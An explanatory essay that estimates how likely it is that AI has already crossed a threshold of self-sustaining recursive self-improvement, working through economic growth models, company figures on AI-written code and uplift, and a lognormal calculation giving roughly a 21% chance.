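# How likely is it that AI has already crossed a recursive self-improvement threshold? Methods of estimation and the problem of calibration

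## What threshold is meant, and what would it mean to have crossed it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the AI that follows it. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has become a practical question because the companies that build the most capable systems now use them to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Many people in the industry believe this process has a threshold beyond which progress keeps speeding up by itself. There is no direct way to measure whether AI has already crossed it, and people who estimate the probability often have different thresholds in mind.

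The British mathematician I. J. Good made the founding argument in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His premises do not support the word "unquestionably", because a machine can be a better designer than any human and still take longer to design each successor than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat AI research as a problem in the economics of growth. They point out that the explosion may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if a shortage of some other input holds back progress.

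Cunningham and colleagues tentatively trace the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who extended Good's argument in 2001 and 2008. Writers have since applied it to quite different things. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses it on his blog for AI systems that help train their successors, and by that definition it is already here. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses it for models that go on learning after their training has ended, which is a different subject. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in mid-2026, "We are not there yet."

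### Four claims under one name

Cunningham and colleagues respond to this confusion by defining the parts separately. Their definitions yield four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false.

The weakest threshold is that some feedback exists, meaning that a system's output is later fed back into it. Most technologies arguably meet this threshold. Engineers design new computer chips on computers that run on older ones, and AI has long had similar loops. For example, an engineer may let an AI model write training code but still choose the experiments and interpret the results, so the research would stop without the engineer.

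A stronger claim is that AI research is automatable, meaning that AI could, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. This is a claim about AI's abilities. Full automation, in which AI does all the work of designing and building its successor without human involvement, also depends on what companies allow, so it may come much later or never. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said in November 2026 that Google would not give up human supervision entirely, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). A company with that policy could have a system able to do all of its research without fully automating that research.

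Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Good's argument moves directly from automated research to this kind of acceleration, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and needs twelve months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. The same chips can then do twice as much research per month. But the easy ideas have been used up, so the next doubling takes three times as much research and therefore eighteen months. At the same ratios, the doubling after that takes twenty-seven. Progress slows down even though the research is fully automated and each gain in efficiency speeds up the research that follows.

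If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second doubling takes nine months and the third a little under seven, so the acceleration sustains itself. (The growth models express this balance between faster research and harder problems as a formal condition.) This could happen even if a human staff of constant size still chose every experiment, provided that better AI multiplied their output by enough. Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-sustaining acceleration.

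The strongest claim is the intelligence explosion. If the doubling times in the accelerating case kept shrinking at the same rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first four years, and efficiency would reach infinity at the end of them. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Most people use it more loosely, for a very large and fast rise in capability driven by feedback. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* uses it for compounding progress in which each generation of AI designs the next.

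Acceleration can fall short of an explosion in either sense. Progress that doubled once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third, and so on would accelerate forever but still be finite on every date. A real speed-up would probably also meet limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can at most double in efficiency, however capable the AI improving it. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI begins to help with the bottleneck.

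### Which of these is the threshold

The threshold meant here is the start of self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. Feedback from AI into its own development is too weak a test because it has existed for a long time, and infinite growth describes mathematical models better than actual research. Full automation of AI research is worth asking about, but it is a different event, since the acceleration could begin before it or fail to begin after it.

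AI might improve only slightly faster the day after crossing this threshold than the day before. The crossing may not be permanent, because the feedback can weaken again when an input runs short. The acceleration may also be limited to certain tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will get rapidly better at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as optimising algorithms, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy grows at a more ordinary pace. In that case, a laboratory could be well past the threshold with little sign of it in national output.

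Requiring outside inputs to stay fixed also excludes a loop that is already running. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues analyse this loop in an extended version of their model, with a separate condition. Someone who counts the loop towards the threshold will estimate a higher probability than someone who leaves it out, even from the same data.

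### The quantities involved

Estimates of where AI stands relative to the threshold use several measures, including compute, which is the amount of calculation that chips perform. Training compute goes into the run that produces the finished model. Experimental compute goes into the trial runs that researchers use to find out which ideas work. Inference compute is used to operate the finished model, whether it answers customers or does research for its developer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

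The distinction matters because an AI that does research needs chips both to think and to test its ideas. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. That is a large change in how the company works, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what any laboratory spends on inference for research, and they suspect this spending is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

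Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. One simple way to track it is to measure the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. By the figure Cunningham and colleagues use, this requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. This measure covers only the first stage of training, and broader measures give faster rates.

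Capability needs a scale too, and any single benchmark, or standard set of test problems, soon becomes too easy to provide one. Anthropic notes that on SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A point on this index has no natural meaning, but comparisons give a sense of its size. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Based on the slope across models that Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data, ten times as much training compute goes with roughly 15 more points. The index still measures performance on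 test problems, and a one-point gain may be much more useful to a research team at one level of capability than at another.

Uplift is the factor by which AI use raises the output of a researcher or engineer. It is easy to overstate when AI speeds up only part of the work. If an engineer spends half the week writing code and AI makes the coding four times as fast, the same work still takes five-eighths of a week, so the uplift is 1.6, not 4. The organisation may gain less than that. For example, when Anthropic's engineers began to produce far more code, human review became the new bottleneck.

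### How much of the work AI does now

Almost all the figures on this come from the companies. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code. The count covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures Claude's share of the research, because a thousand lines of routine code count for more than a one-line decision about which experiment to run.

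Anthropic's evidence on research itself comes from particular tests. In April 2026 it published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

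Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments from real working sessions in which a human had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Its researchers showed Claude models the work up to that point and had another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judge whether the model's or the human's next step was better. Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, beat the human choice 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 129 moments were picked because the human had room to improve, so the 64% is not evidence that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. The company says that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

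Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, told a round table on the model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 that the company was starting to step onto the "RSI treadmill", with Gemini models already helping to build the next ones, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more cautious, as summarised by the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). It says that AI writes more than 75% of production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In September, agents handled 11.9% of pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) entirely by themselves, up from 7.5% in April, and a human still had to edit the rest. The report also says that the laboratory had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration of its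 AI research.

### A probability about the present

The claim that AI has already crossed the threshold is true or false today, and a probability for it expresses how far the available evidence points one way or the other. A doctor makes the same kind of statement by putting the chance of an infection at 30% before the test comes back, but there is no such test for AI. There is also no set date for checking the claim, as there is for a forecast such as "An AI will build its successor without human help before 2029."

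The threshold is defined by what progress would do if outside inputs stopped growing, but those inputs are growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI improves faster this year than last, the extra people and chips may be the whole reason, and no company will stop hiring and buying chips for two years to test this. Because we cannot observe directly whether AI has crossed the threshold, any estimate has to rely on indicators such as uplift and the pace of algorithmic progress.

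The choice of threshold can change that number more than any indicator does. Two people who accept every figure given above could answer 95% and 5% without disagreeing about any fact, if the first takes "crossed" to mean that AI does a substantial part of the work of building its successors and the second takes it to mean that progress would keep accelerating with staff and chips frozen. Much of the public argument also comes from using different thresholds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk has been saying much the same since January. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which reports both remarks, adds that the industry has yet to achieve "full" RSI because humans still select the research goals. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam treats the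 two questions separately. He grants that AI already helps to improve itself, then asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away.

Denials need the same care. Anthropic's "We are not there yet" refers to full automation, so it leaves open whether acceleration has become self-sustaining with humans still in charge. Google DeepMind's statement that AI has not significantly sped up its research from end to end is more directly relevant to the threshold, because a loop that has barely sped up the work is unlikely to sustain itself. But according to ixbt.com, that assessment rests mainly on a survey of twelve senior managers and specialists at the company.

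## When does AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

With staff and chips fixed, AI progress keeps speeding up only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new improvements slows it down. Economists have expressed this condition as a definite threshold, starting from a general model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

### Research without AI

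Applied to AI, Jones's model is a single equation:

improvement per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The positive number β measures how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find as ideas are used up.

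With staff fixed, AI progress sustains its own acceleration only if the exponent of A is above 1. This exponent is an elasticity, the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when efficiency is 1% higher. For example, a laboratory's efficiency might grow by 100% a year at first and later reach four times its starting level. If the elasticity is 0.5, yearly improvement will have doubled by then, and the growth rate will have fallen to 50%. If it is 1, yearly improvement will have quadrupled, and the growth rate will still be 100%. If it is 1.5, yearly improvement will be eight times as large, and the growth rate will have doubled to 200%.

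Since β is positive, progress in Jones's model always slows when the number of researchers stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite historical studies consistent with this. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity was well below 1, so steady progress took ever more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also found an elasticity too low for progress to accelerate without some other feedback.

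### The loop through AI

Cunningham and colleagues add that help in two steps. They let AI capability depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and they let research depend on AI capability as well as on human labour. A gain in efficiency now affects later improvement by two routes. It still changes how hard the next improvement is, as in Jones's model. It also produces a more capable AI from the same training compute, and that AI contributes more to research. To find the strength of a route, one multiplies the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum over the routes:

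direct effect + (response of improvement to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the direct effect is 0.2, that 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and that 1% more capability gives 0.2% more improvement per year. The loop through AI then adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, for a total of 0.6. AI is helping, but progress still slows down if nobody adds staff or chips. If the gain from 1% more capability rose to 0.5%, the loop would add 1.0, the total would be 1.2, and progress would accelerate.

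The condition is easier to compare with data after some rearrangement. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, which produces all the improvements. They then subtract the direct effect from both sides and divide by what remains on the right. This gives a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

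The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% rise in research effort, after allowing for problems getting harder as the field progresses. If progress has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so a field in which both double every year has a return of 1. But progress stops being steady once an acceleration begins, which is when the return matters most. The calculation also assumes that a return estimated mostly from human research applies to research by AI.

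The response of research effort to capability measures how much more research an organisation effectively does when its AI is 1% more capable and its staff and chips are the same. The loop depends on how fast uplift rises from one model to the next, so a high uplift is not enough. If last year's model made engineers four times as productive as they would be without AI, and they are still four times as productive with this year's better model, the extra capability has added nothing and the factor is zero.

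The last factor, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, measures how much better a model becomes when the algorithms improve by 1% and training compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency improves capability as much as doubling training compute, so they can use the known relation between compute and benchmark scores. The choice of capability scale does not affect the product of the factors, because a scale on which capability rises twice as fast doubles this factor and halves the response of research effort to capability.

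### Burtsev's reproduction number

A similar condition comes from the mathematics of stability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers a small extra gain in AI's research ability and works out whether its effect grows or dies away over the following development cycles, much as an epidemiologist works out whether one infection leads to more than one other. His reproduction number is:

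R = (share of the gain that survives the development pipeline × recursive gain) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The recursive gain is how much a rise in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing were wasted. Some of the gain is lost when AI-generated work fails evaluation, can't be run safely, or never reaches the next model. The share that survives therefore depends on the organisation as much as on the AI. It can be high in a laboratory with many human reviewers, if they work quickly, and low even when the AI is highly autonomous. If the recursive gain is 1.2, the surviving share 75% and the rate of hardening 0.6, then R is 1.5 and gains amplify. If slow review cuts the surviving share to 40%, R falls to 0.8 and gains fade, although the AI is as capable as before.

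Burtsev describes his threshold as closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. The two are identical if one measures capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The rate of hardening is then 1 minus the direct effect in Jones's model, the surviving gain is the strength of the loop through AI, and dividing one by the other gives the product of three factors. This agreement is a useful check on the algebra but weaker evidence about real laboratories, because both derivations assume that the pace of research follows smoothly from the current level of AI.

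Burtsev also accounts for the delay before a gain feeds back, since someone must first build, test and deploy the next system. This delay does not affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast gains can amplify. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers and chips the laboratory has. The delay also means that a new crossing can at first look like ordinary progress.

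In his basic model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed. Ord (2026) gives an extreme example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI's only effect were to make research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, but the curve would keep the same shape. Progress that fast could be dangerous even though the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself.

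### Capable AI and cheap AI

Both conditions represent AI's contribution to research as one number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this hides a second requirement. A model with one kind of research labour implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from inference efficiency, how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

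Suppose AI can do the tasks that take up 90% of the time in a research project, people must do the rest, and no task can substitute for another. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project can go at most ten times as fast, because the human tasks still take a tenth of the original time. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Making the AI cheaper doesn't raise this limit, but cutting the human share from 10% to 5% doubles it. AI progress can therefore keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks fast enough.

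Growth in capability alone cannot sustain acceleration either. With a fixed stock of chips, each task that AI takes over draws compute away from its other tasks. Total research cannot exceed what the human staff and the existing AI workforce supply together, and the AI workforce grows only if each AI researcher needs less compute. Tadepalli compares inference efficiency to population growth for this reason. His condition is that the returns on capability and inference efficiency each exceed 1, so a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other.

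In Tadepalli's model, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate without limit. He counts an acceleration only if it lasts as technology advances. Cunningham and colleagues use a looser test that also counts an acceleration that holds only at the current level of technology, so a laboratory could pass their test and fail his.

His model has gaps too. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely a cheaper worker, which omits one of the main ways people expect an explosion to happen.

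### Why a crossing may not last

The factors in the condition can change as AI improves, and most of the known reasons for change would lower them. Human labour is one possible bottleneck. Experiments are another, because an AI that proposes a hundred ideas a day adds little if the chips can test only ten. This limit matters less if more thought can replace some of the experiments, for example by picking the most promising ideas to test. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far this substitution is possible from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

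Training data could also run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists data with experimental compute as limits that may slow software progress. Researchers disagree about how serious the data limit is. One group has argued that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would ease the shortage. Beren Millidge argues instead that most of what is called algorithmic progress is improvement in the data. Better filtering of web text seems to be a one-time gain for a company, but AI might help produce the tasks and examples that models practise on later in training.

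Acceleration may also depend on growing training compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much past algorithmic progress helps mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while training runs keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would then stagnate even if AI kept inventing better algorithms. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow. An AI limited to fixed compute might look for different ones, as university laboratories with few chips already do.

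Even if nothing is in short supply, AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process cuts the run's total compute to 75% of the original, which makes the run a third more efficient. The next doubling cuts it to 62.5%, a gain of a fifth, and the one after that gains about a ninth. However much AI improves that process, the run never becomes more than twice as efficient. These shrinking gains can produce a temporary growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures, where checking takes more.

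The acceleration may also stay confined to narrow capabilities, because the loop uses only the abilities that help with AI research. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in algorithmic efficiency must keep improving them, and Cunningham and colleagues add a term to the condition for how this effect changes. The term is negative if, for example, a shortage of data about practical work makes each gain less useful outside research. Ord makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, a training method that has relied heavily on automatic checks of the answer. Even unlimited compute might not teach a system to do well where no such check exists. Still, an AI that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples, which would help almost everywhere.

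Finally, the stock of improvements may be finite. Burtsev models a case where research gets harder as capability nears the limit of the current approach. Difficulty grows twice as fast as it did at the start when half the distance to the limit is gone, and ten times as fast when nine-tenths is gone, so R must eventually fall below 1. In one of his simulations, R briefly rises a little above 1, then falls back. Human-level AI still arrives after 13 years, compared with 24 years in a simulation without feedback, because the gains from the brief acceleration remain. Even when R never reaches 1, feedback brings the date forward by almost three years. Burtsev chose these parameters for illustration and does not offer the dates as forecasts. A new approach to building AI could replenish the stock and start another acceleration.

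Ord describes a less abrupt ending. As AI takes over from people, the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time, can fall from human towards machine timescales, and progress accelerates while it falls. Training runs and experiments probably set some minimum. Once the loop reaches it, progress could stop accelerating and continue at a constant rate, much faster than today's, before later levelling off. Ord concludes that a measured elasticity above 1 is some, but limited, evidence for a coming explosion, since nobody can infer the whole curve from a short stretch of it.

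### Weak loops that add up

Several loops can together pass a threshold that none of them passes alone. In one loop, better inference algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can improve training methods. Those methods yield more capable AI, which finds better inference algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop's strength adds to that of the original loop. Because it needs no new hardware, it counts fully towards self-sustaining acceleration.

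They also cite a sign that the loop is weak at present. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human labour fell much less. The agents' result comes from a single run on a single problem, so it shows how the loop could stall but is little evidence of how strong the loop is inside a large company.

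The loops through revenue add up in the same way, although the threshold excludes them because they depend on growing inputs. The extended condition of Cunningham and colleagues sums the strengths of three loops: the original loop, the loop through training compute and data, and the loop through research compute. If these strengths were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, no loop could sustain acceleration by itself, but the sum would be 1.1 and the whole system would accelerate.

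*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, where advances in one research field also help others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating software research fully and other research by only 5% makes growth infinite within six years. Because this result relies partly on reinvested output, it does not carry over to a system with fixed inputs.

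Transfer between laboratories is different, since it needs no extra staff or compute. Suppose there are two identical laboratories, and an extra gain of 1 in either leads to a further gain of 0.7 in the same laboratory and 0.4 in the other, through published papers, shared software or people changing jobs. Each laboratory is below the threshold on its own. But if both start with a gain of 1, each gains 1.1 in the next cycle, then 1.21, and so on. Burtsev extends his reproduction number to any number of laboratories with unequal links. In his simulations, three laboratories that are all below 1 but share a great deal get from human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years. Three more secretive laboratories, including a leader exactly at 1, take 6.1 years, even though he gives them more research effort and a shorter development cycle. The parameters are again invented, but the mechanism means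 that accurate figures from one company could show it is below the threshold even when the industry as a whole is above it.

### Good's argument against the condition

One can grant Good his machine, which outdoes people at every intellectual task, and check whether an intelligence explosion follows. Such a machine removes the labour bottleneck completely, because AI can now do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the number of AI workers that the chips can run, which in the standard model that Ord describes is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Substituting this for L in Jones's equation, with compute fixed, gives:

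improvement per year = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency now doubles research effort, so the last two of the three factors multiply to 1, and the product equals the return to research, λ divided by β. Ignoring duplicated work, that return is above 1 if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling takes three times as much, the return is about 0.6, and if it takes one and a half times as much, the return is about 1.7. Good's premise is about how capable the machine is compared with people, which doesn't determine λ or β, and published estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of 1.

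Good's machine would also need chips to test its designs and time to build them. Ord proves that if every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Good's conclusion could still hold in the looser sense of a very large and fast rise in capability.

The best defence of Good is that the equation includes the number of AI workers but not their intelligence. Ord notes that it describes an explosion of labour and is something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. A more intelligent machine might find improvements that no number of human-level researchers would find, in which case a return estimated from human research would be too low. But in each generation, the gain in intelligence would still have to outpace the growing difficulty of the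 next gain, and Good gave no reason to think it would.

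## What probability do the growth models give today?

Cunningham and colleagues' estimates for the three factors in their condition multiply to about 0.56, while self-sustaining acceleration requires a product above 1. They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak, though it appears to be getting stronger. But a plausible change to one input can raise the product above 1 or cut it to a third.

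### The fitted condition

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. They use an estimate from 2024 that efficiency triples every year, and they assume that effort triples too, because staff numbers and the stock of chips have both grown at about that pace. Since growth compounds, the calculation uses logarithms, and the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

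They estimate how much capability responds to efficiency from the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against training compute, which is about 6.5. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore adds about 0.065 points to the index. With these two factors fixed, the product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

The remaining factor is how much uplift each point adds. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence of uplift in engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since estimated their own uplift at about fourfold, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% a point, since sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to roughly four.

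To illustrate the shortfall, suppose a laboratory with fixed staff and chips triples its algorithmic efficiency in one year. Its models gain about 7 points. If each point raises research output by 9%, the laboratory can do nearly 1.9 times as much research as before. But with a return of 1, and ignoring duplicated work, it needs three times as much research to triple efficiency again in a year, so the next tripling takes about 19 months. At 15% a point, research output would also triple, and the next tripling would take a year.

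Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and say they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability. They think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. That estimate also doesn't quite match the 16 points, because Anthropic published it with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Corrections that raise the product

The threshold depends on how much the next point of capability adds, which can differ from the average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 of the 16 points added nothing and the last 8 brought the whole fourfold gain, the current figure would be ln 4 ÷ 8, or about 17% a point, and the product would be 1.13. Nobody can tell this case from a steady rise with only a starting value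 and an end value.

Algorithms may also be improving faster than the calculation assumes. The threefold rate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and is based on data that end in 2023. For the whole development process, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a 2026 estimate of tenfold by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The tenfold rate raises the return to research to ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1. Each point then has to add only about 7%, so the existing 9% is enough, and the product is 1.18.

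However, the tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Combined with tenfold algorithmic progress and a response of 6.5, that growth should raise the index by about 25 points a year. With threefold progress, the index should rise by about 17. Claude models gained 16 points in more than a year, which fits the lower rate much better. Cutting the response from 6.5 to about 4 would allow the tenfold rate, but it would also lower the product to 0.73. This check isn't conclusive, because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce and Anthropic's own compute may have grown more slowly than the industry's.

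### Corrections that lower it

The simplest is a smaller uplift. If AI has only doubled the output of Anthropic's staff, each point has added about 4%, and the product is 0.28.

Even if AI did make researchers four times as productive, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs experiments. In the model, an input's share of research spending measures its contribution to effort, if the laboratory spends its money well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training an AI model. If labour's share of research effort is also a third, the fourfold gain in productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% a point, which gives a product of 0.19.

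Research effort has probably also grown more than threefold a year recently. The fitted return leaves out a large new input, OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute spent on coding inference. If, for illustration, such inference averaged 5% of research spending during those six months while staff and experiments grew at their usual rates, effort would have been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Unless algorithmic progress had also sped up, the return would be 0.73, and each point would have to add 21%. A recent, high rate of algorithmic progress should likewise be compared with the recent growth in effort. Tenfold progress with 4.5-fold growth in effort gives a product of 0.86.

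A second way to estimate the response of effort to capability doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older data that one point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the effect on total effort. Even with the 30% estimate, that share would have to be about half to reach the 15% threshold, and with the 15% estimate, the whole research budget would not be enough.

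The actual share is not public and is probably still low. If it were 10%, the product would be between 0.1 and 0.2. That estimate could be too low if laboratories have been spending much less on AI researchers than they are worth, and a hundredfold rise in six months suggests that at least one laboratory was underspending.

### From the product to a probability

Turning the product into a probability requires a judgement about how far wrong it could be. The calculation here is an illustration, not a published estimate. Errors in the factors multiply, so it is reasonable to treat the logarithm of the product as normally distributed, which makes the product itself lognormal. With a median of 0.563 and a log standard deviation of s, the chance that the true value is above 1 is:

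1 − Φ(ln(1 ÷ 0.563) ÷ s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 0.7, the median has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the chance that AI has crossed the threshold is 21%. That chance falls to 8% if s is 0.4 (a factor of about 1.5) and rises to 28% if s is 1.0 (a factor of about 2.7).

The smallest spread, 0.4, is hard to defend because Tadepalli uses that log standard deviation for the rate of efficiency progress alone. Using it for the whole product would treat the effect of AI on research as known exactly. A spread of 0.7 allows the remaining inputs together to be wrong by a factor of about 1.8, which seems more realistic because the main one of these comes from a staff survey.

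The median matters more than the spread, though. As long as the median is below 1, the probability stays below 50%, however wide the spread. Changing the inputs can raise it to 50%, as the table shows for a spread of 0.7.

| Inputs | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed | Product | Chance above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 9% | 15% | 0.56 | 21% |
| Whole fourfold uplift came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% | 1.13 | 57% |
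| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 | 59% |
| Tenfold a year, with capability response cut to 4 | 9% | 12% | 0.73 | 32% |
| Research effort grows 4.5-fold a year | 9% | 21% | 0.41 | 10% |
| Uplift is only twofold | 4% | 15% | 0.28 | 4% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 0.19 | 1% |

These cases are not equally likely, so their average is not meaningful. The two cases above 50% each depend on a favourable assumption that the data do not establish, and the tenfold case also conflicts with how fast the index has risen. The labour correction follows from the model's own treatment of spending, although the one-third share is an old estimate. On balance, the corrections make 21% look somewhat high for this model.

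All these percentages assume that the condition itself is right and only its inputs are uncertain. If the condition leaves out something important, a wider spread around 0.56 does not correct for that. If someone gives the condition a 70% chance of being roughly right, and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI has crossed the threshold if the condition is wrong, the overall probability would be 16% instead of 21%. If that 5% were 40%, for example because gains spread between laboratories more than the model allows, the overall probability would be 27%. Growth models can't supply these weights. There is some evidence, however, on two of the assumptions most likely to be wrong: that a shortage of compute won't hold research back, and that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

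### Can thought replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1 for researchers and compute, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of experiments with more thought. If it is below 1, compute limits how much research the laboratory can do, however many AI researchers it runs.

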